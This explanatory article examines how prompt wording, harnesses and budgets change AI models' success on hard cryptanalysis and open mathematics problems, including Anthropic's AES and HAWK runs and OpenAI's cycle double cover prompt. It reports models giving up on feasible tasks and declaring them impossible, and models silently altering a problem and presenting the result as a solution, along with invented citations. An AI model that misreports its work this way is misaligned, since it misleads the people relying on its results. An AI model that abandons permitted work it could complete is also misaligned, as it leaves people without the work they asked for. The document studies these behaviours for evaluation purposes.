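# How prompt framing changes AI models' performance on difficult tasks

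## What capability evaluations measure and where prompts enter

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives an AI model. Framing is the way a prompt presents a task, as distinct from the task itself. It includes remarks on how hard the task is, why someone wants it done and how much effort to spend. Framing matters most near the limit of what models can do, because a model sometimes declines a hard task or stops early, assuming that nobody could do it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude at first would not look for better attacks on AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. After researchers changed its instructions, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who had stopped at the early replies would have recorded a failure, even though the model could succeed.

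Capability evaluations record such successes and failures. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines them as tests that measure how AI models perform on certain tasks. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

### One task, from prompt to score

An evaluation usually contains many tasks, each with a fixed input and a rule for success. A model's output varies between attempts, so testers often give it the same task several times. Each independent attempt from a fresh start is called a run. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, scores the result. The model operates within a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that gives it tools, memory and turns. A score for an AI agent therefore measures the model and its harness together,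 as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

Some of the clearest examples come from cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in the methods that keep data secret or prove who sent it. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and a digital signature lets the recipient confirm the sender. The cryptanalyst tries to recover the key, forge the signature or do something else that the design is meant to prevent. Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round. Researchers often study reduced-round ciphers, which use fewer rounds than the full design, to learn how close their methods come to breaking the full cipher. Cryptanalysis suits testing because anyone can check a practical attack by running it and seeing, for example, whether it recovers the key, without following the reasoning behind it. Other attacks improve on the best known attacks in theory but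 are far too slow to run. The AES result is one of these, so people had to check it by working through the argument.

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) contains 191 tasks on real cryptographic schemes, most of them entries in competitions run by the US standards agency NIST. One task concerns Edon-K, a method for two parties to settle on a shared secret key. The model gets the source code, some documentation and a time limit, and it works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It must look for a weakness, choose which security property to attack and write a script that breaks the scheme. A separate program holds all the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules permit. The test harness then runs the script again against freshly drawn secrets, and the run counts as a break if the script succeeds.

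Fluri and colleagues required at least 17 wins in 20 games for properties where random guessing would win half the time. Guessing would reach that threshold about once in a thousand tries. Each model had two runs per task and passed if either succeeded. This is a case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. Claude Mythos 5, the strongest of the five models, broke 42 of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks.

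On most unsolved tasks in that group, the model found the right weakness but used up its budget before it had working code. Such a run gets the same score as one in which the model never started.

### What a model can do and what it does by default

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. The word "tried" makes the account hard to apply, because testers see only what a model does, and whether it makes a serious effort depends partly on how they ask. A more usable definition is that a capability is what a model can do under some realistic set of instructions, tools and resources. The model's default behavior, with a plain prompt and ordinary settings,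 is its performance under one such set.

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools, settings and resources used to bring out what a model can do. According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, testers can write prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise one another. The institute says research has found the gains from such techniques to be comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing power used for training. Under-elicitation is testing a model in a way that leaves its score below what it could reach.

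Testers can also tune a prompt too much. If they keep adjusting it on the questions that produce the final score, it may work well on those questions and little else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. Not every evaluation needs the highest score a model can reach. A business choosing a model for customer service wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, and a researcher comparing two prompts has to keep the other settings the same. But the network warns in its guide that a badly suited prompt reveals little about what a model is capable of.

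A score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, requires developers to list their elicitation methods because identical models can perform very differently on the same task. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

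### Attempts and successes

A model cannot solve a problem it never works on. As long as the grader gives no credit to runs without an attempt, this identity holds:

success rate = attempt rate × success rate among attempts

The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the model works on the assigned task rather than declining it or switching to an easier one. Suppose a model attempts a hard problem in 10% of runs and 40% of those attempts succeed. Its success rate is 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. If a different prompt raises the attempt rate to 90% and 40% of attempts still succeed, the success rate becomes 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%, a ninefold increase with no change in the model's ability.

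Assuming that the success rate among attempts stays at 40% is optimistic. Perhaps the model started work unprompted only when it had already spotted a promising approach, in which case the extra attempts will succeed less often. If the additional 80 percentage points of attempts succeed 10% of the time, they add 8 percentage points to the original 4% overall success rate, bringing it to 12%. The success rate among attempts, meanwhile, falls from 40% to about 13%. Someone who looked only at that rate would think the new prompt had hurt performance, even though overall success had tripled.

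The grading condition also matters, because a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will be right half the time without trying to solve the problem. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, avoids this by counting only formal proofs that two independent checking programs accept.

Son, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchMath-14K*, come close to measuring an attempt rate directly. They collected 14,056 research-level mathematics problems, had AI models write solutions and read 100 of the responses themselves. In 25 of these, the model had not attempted the problem. In 21 of the 25 it declared the problem open and listed some useful references, and in the other four it changed the task without saying so and presented the result as a solution. They then ran one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, twice on each of 500 problems, once with an added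 prompt that required it to engage with the original problem and identify any steps it could not resolve. With the added prompt, non-attempts fell from 22% to 0%. A second model labelled the responses, counting refusals, declarations that the problem was open and surveys of known results as non-attempts. It could have missed responses that subtly changed the problem, so the true attempt rate with the added prompt may be somewhat below 100%.

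Two AI judges accepted only 3.7% and 4.3% of 1,000 responses sampled from the dataset. If about 4% of attempts succeed, raising the attempt rate from 78% to 100% increases the success rate from roughly 3% to 4%. Wording can make a large difference to a score only where the model's attempts have a fair chance of succeeding.

### What a prompt can change

The attempt rate captures a prompt's effect on whether a model starts a task. A prompt can also change how long the model persists, which method it chooses and how readily it claims success. Persistence and method both affect the success rate among attempts, so a prompt can change that rate too without giving the model new knowledge.

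Persistence varies a great deal between models. Yao and colleagues gave seven models three hours on each of 40 recently solved problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models ended most runs within minutes, with medians between 0.3 and 4.1 minutes. The researchers then had the harness repeatedly reopen the same session and state the remaining budget until the model submitted something that passed a preliminary check, the budget ran out, or the model had long stopped using its tools. Without access to outside sources, GPT-6.1-sol went from 2 solved problems to 7, Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0 to 4, and GPT-6-luna from 0 to 2. The four open-weight models, which had initially run longer, changed by at most two problems, and one of them got worse.

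These numbers don't isolate the effect of wording, because the reopened sessions also had much more computing time. With only one run per problem, a change of one or two problems could easily be luck. Most of the reopened Claude Sonnet 5.5 sessions continued without progress, with the model repeating that none was possible.

A willing and persistent model can still fail because of the method it chooses. In the cryptanalysis tests, Claude Opus 4.8 failed three tasks on which it attempted a harder kind of break than the rules required, while each of the other models succeeded with an easier one. Material supplied with a task can influence this choice, sometimes for the worse. When Fluri and colleagues gave the model the published paper describing an attack on the scheme, it did better on some tasks. On one task, though, it followed the paper's computationally intensive attack and missed one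 that needed far less computation, which it had found without the paper.

A model's readiness to claim success affects what it reports but not its actual result. The four disguised swaps that Son and colleagues found are such claims. How much such claims distort an evaluation depends on the grader. They won't affect a program that executes an attack script, but a person or model reading a long proof may be deceived. Prompting a model to make more attempts doesn't necessarily lead to more fabrication. The prompt that eliminated non-attempts in the 500-problem test also cut the share of responses with apparently invented citations from 38% to 7%. That prompt also asked the model to identify its own gaps, so the result may not carry over to prompts that only demand an answer.

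### Feasibility statements, exhortations and hints

Prompts that get a model to work harder can differ in how much they tell it. An exhortation asks the model to try harder or keep going but does not tell it whether the task can be done. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) gives an example from work on an open problem about AdaBoost, a machine-learning algorithm. Claude Opus 4.6 regularly refused to engage because it recognised the problem as open, and the researchers had the same difficulty with every model they used. Follow-up messages, including one with the words "you must keep pushing", led to no real progress. The researchers eventually found a counterexample with a different workflow, so the problem was solvable. This is one team's account of one problem, without a controlled comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that encouragement alone is enough.

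A feasibility statement tells the model that the task can be done or that a solution exists. This information is often valuable, since a mathematician who learns that a conjecture has a proof will search differently from one who doesn't know. Benchmark designers treat such statements as information. Yao and colleagues, for example, removed lines from their problem files that would have revealed whether a problem had been solved. Whether a feasibility statement belongs in a realistic test depends on who will use the model and what they know. An engineer repairing a program that worked yesterday can truthfully say that a fix exists, but someone working on an open problem usually cannot say that it has a solution.

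A hint gives the model information about the solution, as the attack papers did in the cryptanalysis tests. A model that succeeds only with the hint has shown that it can do the task with that help, which is easier than doing it unaided.

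## The AES and HAWK cryptanalysis runs

In July 2026 Anthropic published two results from its model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had earlier used to find and exploit flaws in software. They are the attack on a weakened version of AES and an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic also released the messages its researcher sent during the AES work, including the spelling mistakes, and a 75-page account of the session in which the key idea appeared. With these, readers can follow fairly closely how the model first gave up and later set a record.

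### The messages in the AES work

The AES researcher built a harness in which Claude could propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, then asked it for an attack better than the best published one. The first runs targeted weakened versions of AES-128 with five to seven rounds instead of the full ten, and they were unsuccessful. In one message, Claude called the five- and six-round versions "just genuinely hard" and wrote, "If you want a different outcome, the target has to change". In another, it said a search had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher.

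The messages read as something milder than the refusal to engage that Anthropic describes. They mention a search that found nothing, so at least some of these runs probably did work on the problem and stopped once the obvious approaches had failed. Claude's remark that there was nothing easy to find also looks accurate, given how much work the eventual success took.

The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try", and that the models needed a good amount of prompting. Claude then rewrote the harness. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) explains that the researchers had let the model change parts of its own agent loop, the program that repeatedly calls the model and feeds it results. The new version included an instruction to look for genuinely novel ideas, and the model found some that Anthropic says would help against six-round AES.

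Next the researcher asked "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning the seven-round version, and said that the whole point was to beat existing approaches. Over the following three days Claude produced several hundred million tokens, the words and word fragments that models read and write. It received three more substantive messages in that time:

- A few hours in, Claude was still searching for simple attacks. The researcher wrote that a highly intelligent model should work like a top researcher and find new ones.
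- The next morning Claude wanted to switch to a different cipher. The researcher answered "no we don't want to change the targets" and asked for something worth publishing.
- That night the researcher sent what Anthropic calls words of encouragement, saying that the aim was proper research and not "low hanging fruit".

Three days later Claude came up with the idea it named the Möbius Bridge, and within a few more days it had refined this into the published attack. By then it had written one billion tokens, which cost roughly $100,000 in API fees.

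None of the messages contains a cryptographic idea or states that a better attack exists. The remark about models not trying comes closest, since it implies that their pessimism is mistaken. But the researcher also moved the work to a different version of the cipher, blocked a change of target and rejected results that were too easy, and such decisions can steer a project a good deal even without technical help. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also notes that the model did not decide for itself to study AES or to publish anything.

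### The session that produced the idea

Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) covers the single session in which the idea first appeared. Mythos Preview rewrote the raw log for clarity, keeping every action but summarising the programs it ran and their output. The session's brief is therefore mostly paraphrased, with a few direct quotations.

That brief was far more elaborate than the researcher's messages. The model's role was "inventor", and its task was to create a new family of attacks on a par with the few that have shaped the field since 1990. The target was six rounds, though other sessions had already worked on seven. The brief ruled out five established families as the main approach, including the one the final seven-round attack belongs to. It suggested nine directions and set out a working method, which was to pick one mathematical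 object, follow it through the cipher round by round, and, if it failed, find out why before trying another. The model had 30 processor cores and 24 hours.

The brief also set an unusual standard of success, counting any new object that kept some detectable structure through four or more rounds, even if it led to no attack. It stated that beating the record was not the goal, and its instructions on mindset ended with "Invent a game." As far as the transcript shows, nobody told the model that a solution existed. Under this standard, the model had less reason to declare the task impossible, because it could succeed without improving on existing attacks.

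Anthropic does not say who wrote the brief. Claude probably wrote it while rewriting the harness. If so, the researcher's remark about models not trying reached this session only through a detailed research plan Claude had drawn up.

The session also began with many notes from earlier sessions. Other agents in the same harness had already tested about 200 variants of known attacks on six rounds, and none beat the best published attack. A shared workspace held 12 checked findings, seven proven properties of weakened AES, a table of the best published attacks and three research papers. It also held reports from four earlier inventors and a review, dated 9 April 2026, in which a critic agent judged that the previous batch had not improved any record and recommended abandoning one line of work.

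These notes shaped the discovery. After reading the four inventors' reports, the model observed that they all relied on the same kind of mathematics and that none had tried another kind. It wrote, "That is exactly the gap I want to think about next", and exploring that gap led to the Möbius Bridge. A fresh session with the same encouraging brief but no record of past failures would have needed another way to find this direction.

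The model ended the breakthrough session after 35 turns and about 19 minutes, a little over 1% of its allotted time, although it titled the last entry in its notebook "Hour 6". Its new object had kept its structure for two rounds, short of the required four. The model wrote that its main findings "don't attack AES — they explain AES", and concluded that no new family of the type it had been looking for could exist. The idea survived because the harness saved it in a report, which later sessions read and used to build the seven-round attack. So even with an ambitious brief, the model stopped early and underrated what it had found.

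### The size of the AES result and how people checked it

The best earlier attack in the same setting dates from 2013 and takes as much time as 2^99 AES encryptions. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini, both at Anthropic, put the new attack between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how they count the work. The "200 to 800 times faster" figure comes from comparing this range with 2^99. They also timed the main components of both attacks on a real computer and estimated a speedup of about 360 times over the 2013 attack as published, or about 115 times if the older attack gets the same programming optimisations.

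Another common measure of an attack is the largest of its data, time and memory requirements, and by that measure this attack is no better than before. It still needs the victim to encrypt 2^105 (about 4 × 10^31) messages of the attacker's choosing. Nasr and Carlini give a second version that balances the three requirements, and it improves on the best balanced version of the 2013 attack by a factor of about 6.5.

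Checking the attack was slow because it is too large to run. The pair, who are not experts in cryptography, spent several hundred hours over nearly a month on the checks and the paper. They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher built like AES and recovered all eight keys they tried. For the real seven-round cipher, they used their knowledge of the key to skip the steps that no computer could finish, and the remaining steps recovered the key in all 50 trials. They also proved part of the argument in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Six specialists commented on an early draft, including two of the three cryptographers behind the 2013 attack.

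Nasr and Carlini estimate that the model needed tens of hours to produce the core idea and that they needed hundreds of hours to become confident in it. Anyone repeating this work on another theoretical attack should plan time for both. Checking is even more important when a researcher keeps telling a model to come back with something publishable, because the model can respond with a result that only looks right. Anthropic has not reported how many wrong claims the model made in the AES sessions.

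### The HAWK attack

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for new signature schemes and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. A different Anthropic researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in HAWK's branch of cryptography, ran this project. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together in a sandbox with mathematical software and access to published papers. The researcher mostly managed the project, for example by advising the copies on how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. The team found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, again for roughly $100,000.

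Anthropic mentions no initial refusal or messages of encouragement in the HAWK work, but one agent made a similar misjudgment. Two agents investigated what became the key idea. One rejected it as infeasible, while the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that they had an effective attack. The second agent countered the kind of pessimism that a person had to push back against in the AES work, which suggests that having several agents examine the same idea can sometimes substitute for a better prompt.

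The attack roughly halves HAWK's effective key length. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key falls from 2^64 to 2^38, and Anthropic has released working code. The attack remains impractical against larger versions. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) is more cautious about how much it weakens HAWK-512, which was designed for 128 bits of security. Aumasson puts the new level at no more than 108 bits and, speculatively, as low as 81. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the key size, but compact keys were much of its appeal. They withdrew it from the competition, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*.

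Neither result affects any system in use. Nobody had deployed HAWK. The AES attack reaches only seven of the ten rounds and requires more data than anyone could collect.

Some write-ups have mixed up the two projects. In a short blog post about the announcement, Simon Willison (2026) wrote that Mythos Preview worked for 60 hours in total, at an estimated cost of about $100,000, and that the main human interventions were encouragement not to give up. The 60 hours cover only the HAWK work; the AES work took about a week and cost a further $100,000. His summary gives the impression that encouragement lay behind both results, but Anthropic reports it only for AES.

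### How much the wording contributed

The AES case shows that the model's first answer was a poor guide to its ability. With instructions, tools and a budget that a well-funded team could put together, Mythos Preview improved on a seven-round attack that had been the best in its setting for 13 years. Claude may still be correct that five and six rounds are hard. Anthropic mentions new ideas for six rounds but has not published a record-breaking attack on either version.

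Luck is also a less convincing explanation because the model has had other successes. Anthropic later reported practical attacks on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and on 6 of the 32 rounds of another cipher, Serpent. The LEA attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, while the best earlier attack needed about 2^86 operations. These results are further evidence that the model is good at cryptanalysis, but they don't show whether the wording of the prompts mattered, because Anthropic has not published the prompts.

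How much the remark about models not trying contributed is unknown. Anthropic did not run a control, such as a second set of sessions with the old wording and everything else the same. The remark also set off, or came before, several other changes:

- Claude rewrote the harness, including the instructions that its own later sessions received.
- The target moved to seven rounds. The transcript lists a record from 2024 for six rounds, while the seven-round record dated from 2013, so there may have been more room for improvement.
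- The model kept working until it had produced a billion tokens.
- Later sessions could build on the notes and failures of earlier ones.

Any of these might account for much of the success. The published record doesn't show whether the original harness would have reached the same idea if someone had set it to work on seven rounds and let it run for a week, or whether its sessions would have kept stopping early no matter how many the researcher started.

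Claude found its new six-round ideas after rewriting the harness and before the researcher proposed seven rounds, so the change of target cannot explain them. But the new harness or the extra computing could have produced them, and the researcher's remark might have mattered only because it prompted the rewrite. A different instruction to redesign the harness might have worked equally well.

A proper test would hold the harness, target, notes and token budget fixed, vary only the wording, and run each wording several times. At $100,000 a run, ten runs with each of two wordings would cost $2 million. Comparing short sessions, and measuring only whether the model starts and how long it continues, would be much cheaper. That would show whether the wording changes how often the model attempts the task, but not whether the extra attempts lead to discoveries.

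### What cryptographers made of it

Aumasson calls the AES attack "totally not a surprise" and no threat to the cipher, but finds it noteworthy because new results on AES are rare. Aumasson suggests it may be more significant that Mythos Preview found no stronger attack, let alone one on all ten rounds. Aumasson is confident that language models will not break any established cryptographic scheme, because designers of symmetric ciphers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could use, and researchers have already spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. Aumasson also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes these ciphers as "very messy and robust" and doubts that many more hours of raw intelligence will change that.

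If Aumasson and Green are right, a model's refusal to attack the full AES is a sensible forecast, and rewording the prompt won't help. But a similar refusal turned out to be wrong for seven-round AES. A tester who sees only the refusal can't tell whether it is right.

The early AES runs are also a reason to be careful with Aumasson's point about the missing stronger attack. Claude had also reported finding nothing at seven rounds before the researcher changed the setup and spent far more on the search. Human cryptanalysts' failure to break the full cipher over decades is better evidence of its strength than one model's failure over a few months.

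## Published prompts for open mathematical problems

Several more cases come from mathematics, and OpenAI released the full prompt for one of them. While the AES researcher had nudged Claude along with short messages over several days, OpenAI put all its instructions in a single long message and left a team of AI agents to work from it.

### The cycle double cover prompt

The cycle double cover conjecture concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. A cycle is a closed loop of edges. In the graph formed by the edges of a cube, for instance, the outlines of the six faces are cycles, and every edge belongs to exactly two of them. In the 1970s several mathematicians independently guessed that every graph has a collection of cycles that includes each edge exactly twice, as long as the graph has no bridge, an edge whose removal would cut one part of the graph off from another.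 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the conjecture in July 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof "short, elementary" and thought people could have found it in the 1980s, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* opens with definitions and an exact statement of what the model must prove. Most of the other instructions fit into four groups:

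| Kind of instruction | What OpenAI told the model |
|---|---|
| Feasibility statement | Assume that a complete proof exists |
| Exhortation | Spend at least eight hours; launch new rounds when approaches fail; do not return partial results; do not answer that the problem is open |
| Search strategy | Start with very different approaches; keep most agents unaware of the current favorite; drop a stalled route unless someone has a new idea; have adversarial agents attack every candidate proof |
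| Resources | Up to 64 agents at once; web search for background and standard theorems only |

Two of the exhortations are borderline: the one that rules out partial results and the one that forbids answering that the problem is open. Both restrict what the model may submit and don't literally ask it to try harder. In practice they also encourage it to keep working, because they remove the easiest reasons to stop. In the responses that Son and colleagues read, models usually avoided solving a problem by declaring it open.

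The feasibility statement reads, "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." OpenAI could not have known this, since nobody had a proof. By writing "assume", it avoided presenting a guess as a fact. The sentence still directs the model toward a proof and away from a counterexample. The AES messages contained nothing so explicit. OpenAI's guess turned out to be right, but if the conjecture had been false, all 64 agents would have been searching for a proof that did not exist, and under their instructions they could have finished only by producing a false one.

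OpenAI's prompt asked the model to work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up", but the model finished in just under one hour. The prompt also allowed it to return once it had a complete proof that survived checking, so the model may have given that condition priority. It is unclear whether the eight hours meant elapsed time or the agents' combined working time, which 64 agents working at once would reach in under eight minutes. The instruction may still have stopped the model from giving up early, but one successful run can't show whether it did.

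The prompt discussed in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* has nine bullet points on how to organise the search and only a few lines urging the model on. This is hard to reconcile with the article's opening claim that all it took was telling the AI not to give up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more careful, telling the magazine that most of the prompt was "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". But an instruction to keep agents independent also changes which ideas the system explores. A single agent told to work harder might have spent the extra time on the same dead end.

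The prompt also contains some mathematical knowledge. It names families of approaches that agents might explore and lists mistakes to check for, such as relying on a statement equivalent to the conjecture itself. None of this gives away the solution, but the writer evidently knew, or learned from a model, how proofs of this conjecture tend to go wrong. A test that copied only the encouraging sentences would be a different experiment because it would leave out this knowledge.

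Bloom attributes the success to persistence. He suspects that the key step was a small, counterintuitive twist on a natural approach. He imagines a human mathematician trying the obvious version, watching it fail and moving on, "while the AI does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". If he is right, one of OpenAI's instructions could have hindered the search. OpenAI told the model to abandon a route that had stalled at a major missing step unless someone proposed a "materially new mechanism", and a small variation may not qualify. However, Bloom was reconstructing the process from the finished proof. The agents' working notes would be better evidence of which instructions they followed and when.

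The prompt also gives contradictory instructions for when no complete proof survives. In one bullet, OpenAI tells the model to report its strongest rigorous result and the exact remaining gap. A few lines later, OpenAI forbids it to return a partial result or an isolated missing step. The conflict did no harm in this run because the model had a proof to return. Without one, a model that obeyed the later lines would have no honest way to stop. In the prompt that ended non-attempts, Son and colleagues asked the model to admit such gaps, so forbidding partial results isn't necessary to make a model engage with a problem.

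### Results from simpler prompts

Other people have solved open problems with much simpler setups. In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, entered a 60-year-old problem into GPT-5.4 Pro and got a proof back. The problem, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price used no team of agents and, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, only a single prompt. The article does not print the prompt, which may have contained more than the problem itself.

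Price did not know the history of the problem. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the magazine that the people who had worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They all began with the same standard moves, while the model used a formula that was well known in related areas. This case shows that an elaborate prompt is not always necessary. It does not show how often a simple one is enough, because Price was giving the model Erdős problems as a pastime and the article does not say how many attempts failed. Jared Duker Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had tried to prove the same statement, described the raw proof as poor and said an expert had to sift through it to understand it, so a hurried grader might have marked it wrong.

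A rerun by the research group Epoch AI comes closer to testing whether the exact wording matters. Epoch maintains FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Price and Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student at Cambridge, got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a conjecture from 2019, the first problem in the collection to be solved. Epoch then gave the same problem to other models in its own harness. It reported in *First AI solution on FrontierMath* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve it "at least some of the time".

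One reader commented under the announcement that the original result was "deep into Clever Hans territory", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. On this view, Barreto and Price had found the one sequence of prompts and responses that led to an answer. The rerun is good evidence against that, since models from three companies reached a solution in a harness that neither Barreto nor Price had built. Success rates would make the evidence stronger, because "at least some of the time" could mean one run in four or one in fifty. If the rate is low, a better prompt could still raise it considerably. Epoch also chose this problem for the rerun after somebody had solved it, so the models' success is weak evidence of how they would do on the rest of the collection.

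OpenAI had used much more human guidance in February 2026, when it tried an unreleased model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose authors had found solutions but not published them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI explains that its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented, and passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, staff picked the best of a few attempts by hand. OpenAI considered at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct. It had initially thought the same of a sixth but changed its mind.

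The model was also still in training during the exercise. It solved two problems at the start and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Both the prompts and the model changed, so nobody can separate their effects, and OpenAI itself contrasts the process with a properly controlled evaluation. OpenAI later added an appendix of prompt patterns meant to simulate what its staff had done by hand. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* describes this as a move from a "chaotic sprint" to a simple prompting strategy, which OpenAI believed would be enough for problems of this type. If so, much of the steering was routine enough to write down in advance and depended less on a mathematician's judgment than the February account might suggest.

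### One agent and one prompt

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, all from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) puts the share at almost all. OpenAI states in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

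"One prompt" describes how many messages the model received, but not what they contained. The cycle double cover proof also came from one prompt, which included a feasibility statement, a plan for managing dozens of agents and a list of forbidden answers. A prompt for a single agent would not include instructions for dividing up a team, but it could still state that a solution exists. OpenAI's announcement does not quote the prompt and mentions only ten summaries of the model's reasoning. Leech and colleagues report that the accompanying repository includes prompts for the same ten results, but not for the other 362.

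Newer models did not consistently need less coaxing in these cases. The progression from hand-steering in February to a long prompt and 64 agents in July to one agent and one prompt in October fits such a trend, but two other results do not. In Price's result, an older model solved a problem from a single prompt in April, three months before OpenAI wrote its long one. GPT-6.1-sol is newer than the model behind the July proof, but it still stopped within minutes in most of its three-hour runs for Yao and colleagues.

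The most ambitious results also took more than OpenAI's usual procedure. Leech and colleagues note that this was true of one of the October papers, which proves a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A month earlier, OpenAI had used about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that carry a million-dollar prize. These are differences in resources rather than wording, but they make it harder to argue that the newest models simply work with whatever they are given.

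Perhaps a stronger model needs less encouragement on a given problem because it finds a promising approach sooner, but still gives up on problems at the edge of its ability as quickly as older models did at the edge of theirs. The October results cannot settle this, since OpenAI used a different model on different problems. A direct test would give an older and a newer model the same problems, each with a plain prompt and an elaborate one. If newer models need less encouragement, the elaborate prompt should help them less. The test would need to leave out problems the newer model nearly always solves, because a better prompt could hardly improve those results.

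The Navier–Stokes work also shows that people respond to news about feasibility. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it launched the effort because it had heard rumours that two of the prize problems had been resolved and because its internal model had improved so sharply. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who had spent almost a year on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic, says that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about their work had reached the company. The OpenAI researchers therefore had reason to think a solution was within reach, whatever the agents were told. They ran the model on every open prize problem and a few others, and had the Navier–Stokes resolution about 88 hours after launching the first agents.

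### The missing failures

Almost every prompt described so far is public because it worked. Bloom wrote that AI companies were attacking many open problems at once "and only reporting the successes, of course". The cycle double cover prompt may be a template. Its first line is "Current task statement", and it tells the model not to search for a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark", an odd phrase in a prompt written for one conjecture. If OpenAI gave the same instructions for other problems, those results would be far better evidence of how well the prompt works than its one published success.

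In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on problems with no progress on the main question for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried without success, and asked to see the prompts. Three weeks later, the mathematics blog post *OpenAI, updated* (Persiflage, 2026) reported a rumour that the team had tried around 500 problems. The blogger could not vouch for the source but thought the number was within the expected range.

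If the rumour is true, the success rate was about 2%. If each failure also cost as much as a success, the effort cost up to $1 million, or $100,000 per solved problem, which is fifty times the figure OpenAI gave. However, a commenter on the blog had heard that OpenAI was also holding back many unreleased results. If so, the success rate would be higher and the cost per solution lower.

*OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems for the October release, so the 372 results amount to a little over 9%. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, the rate is just under 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The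 gap may have nothing to do with prompting, since an easier set of problems or a looser standard of success could produce the higher rate. Readers can't tell without a description of how OpenAI chose the problems.

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI companies publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for every result. The recommendations come from an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and draw on more than 600 replies to a survey of the mathematical community. When a company releases many results at once, the group also wants it to disclose how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models tried and failed to solve. OpenAI says it drew on these recommendations for the October release. It published the number of attempts and an average cost, but it published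 prompts and reasoning summaries for fewer than 3% of the results.

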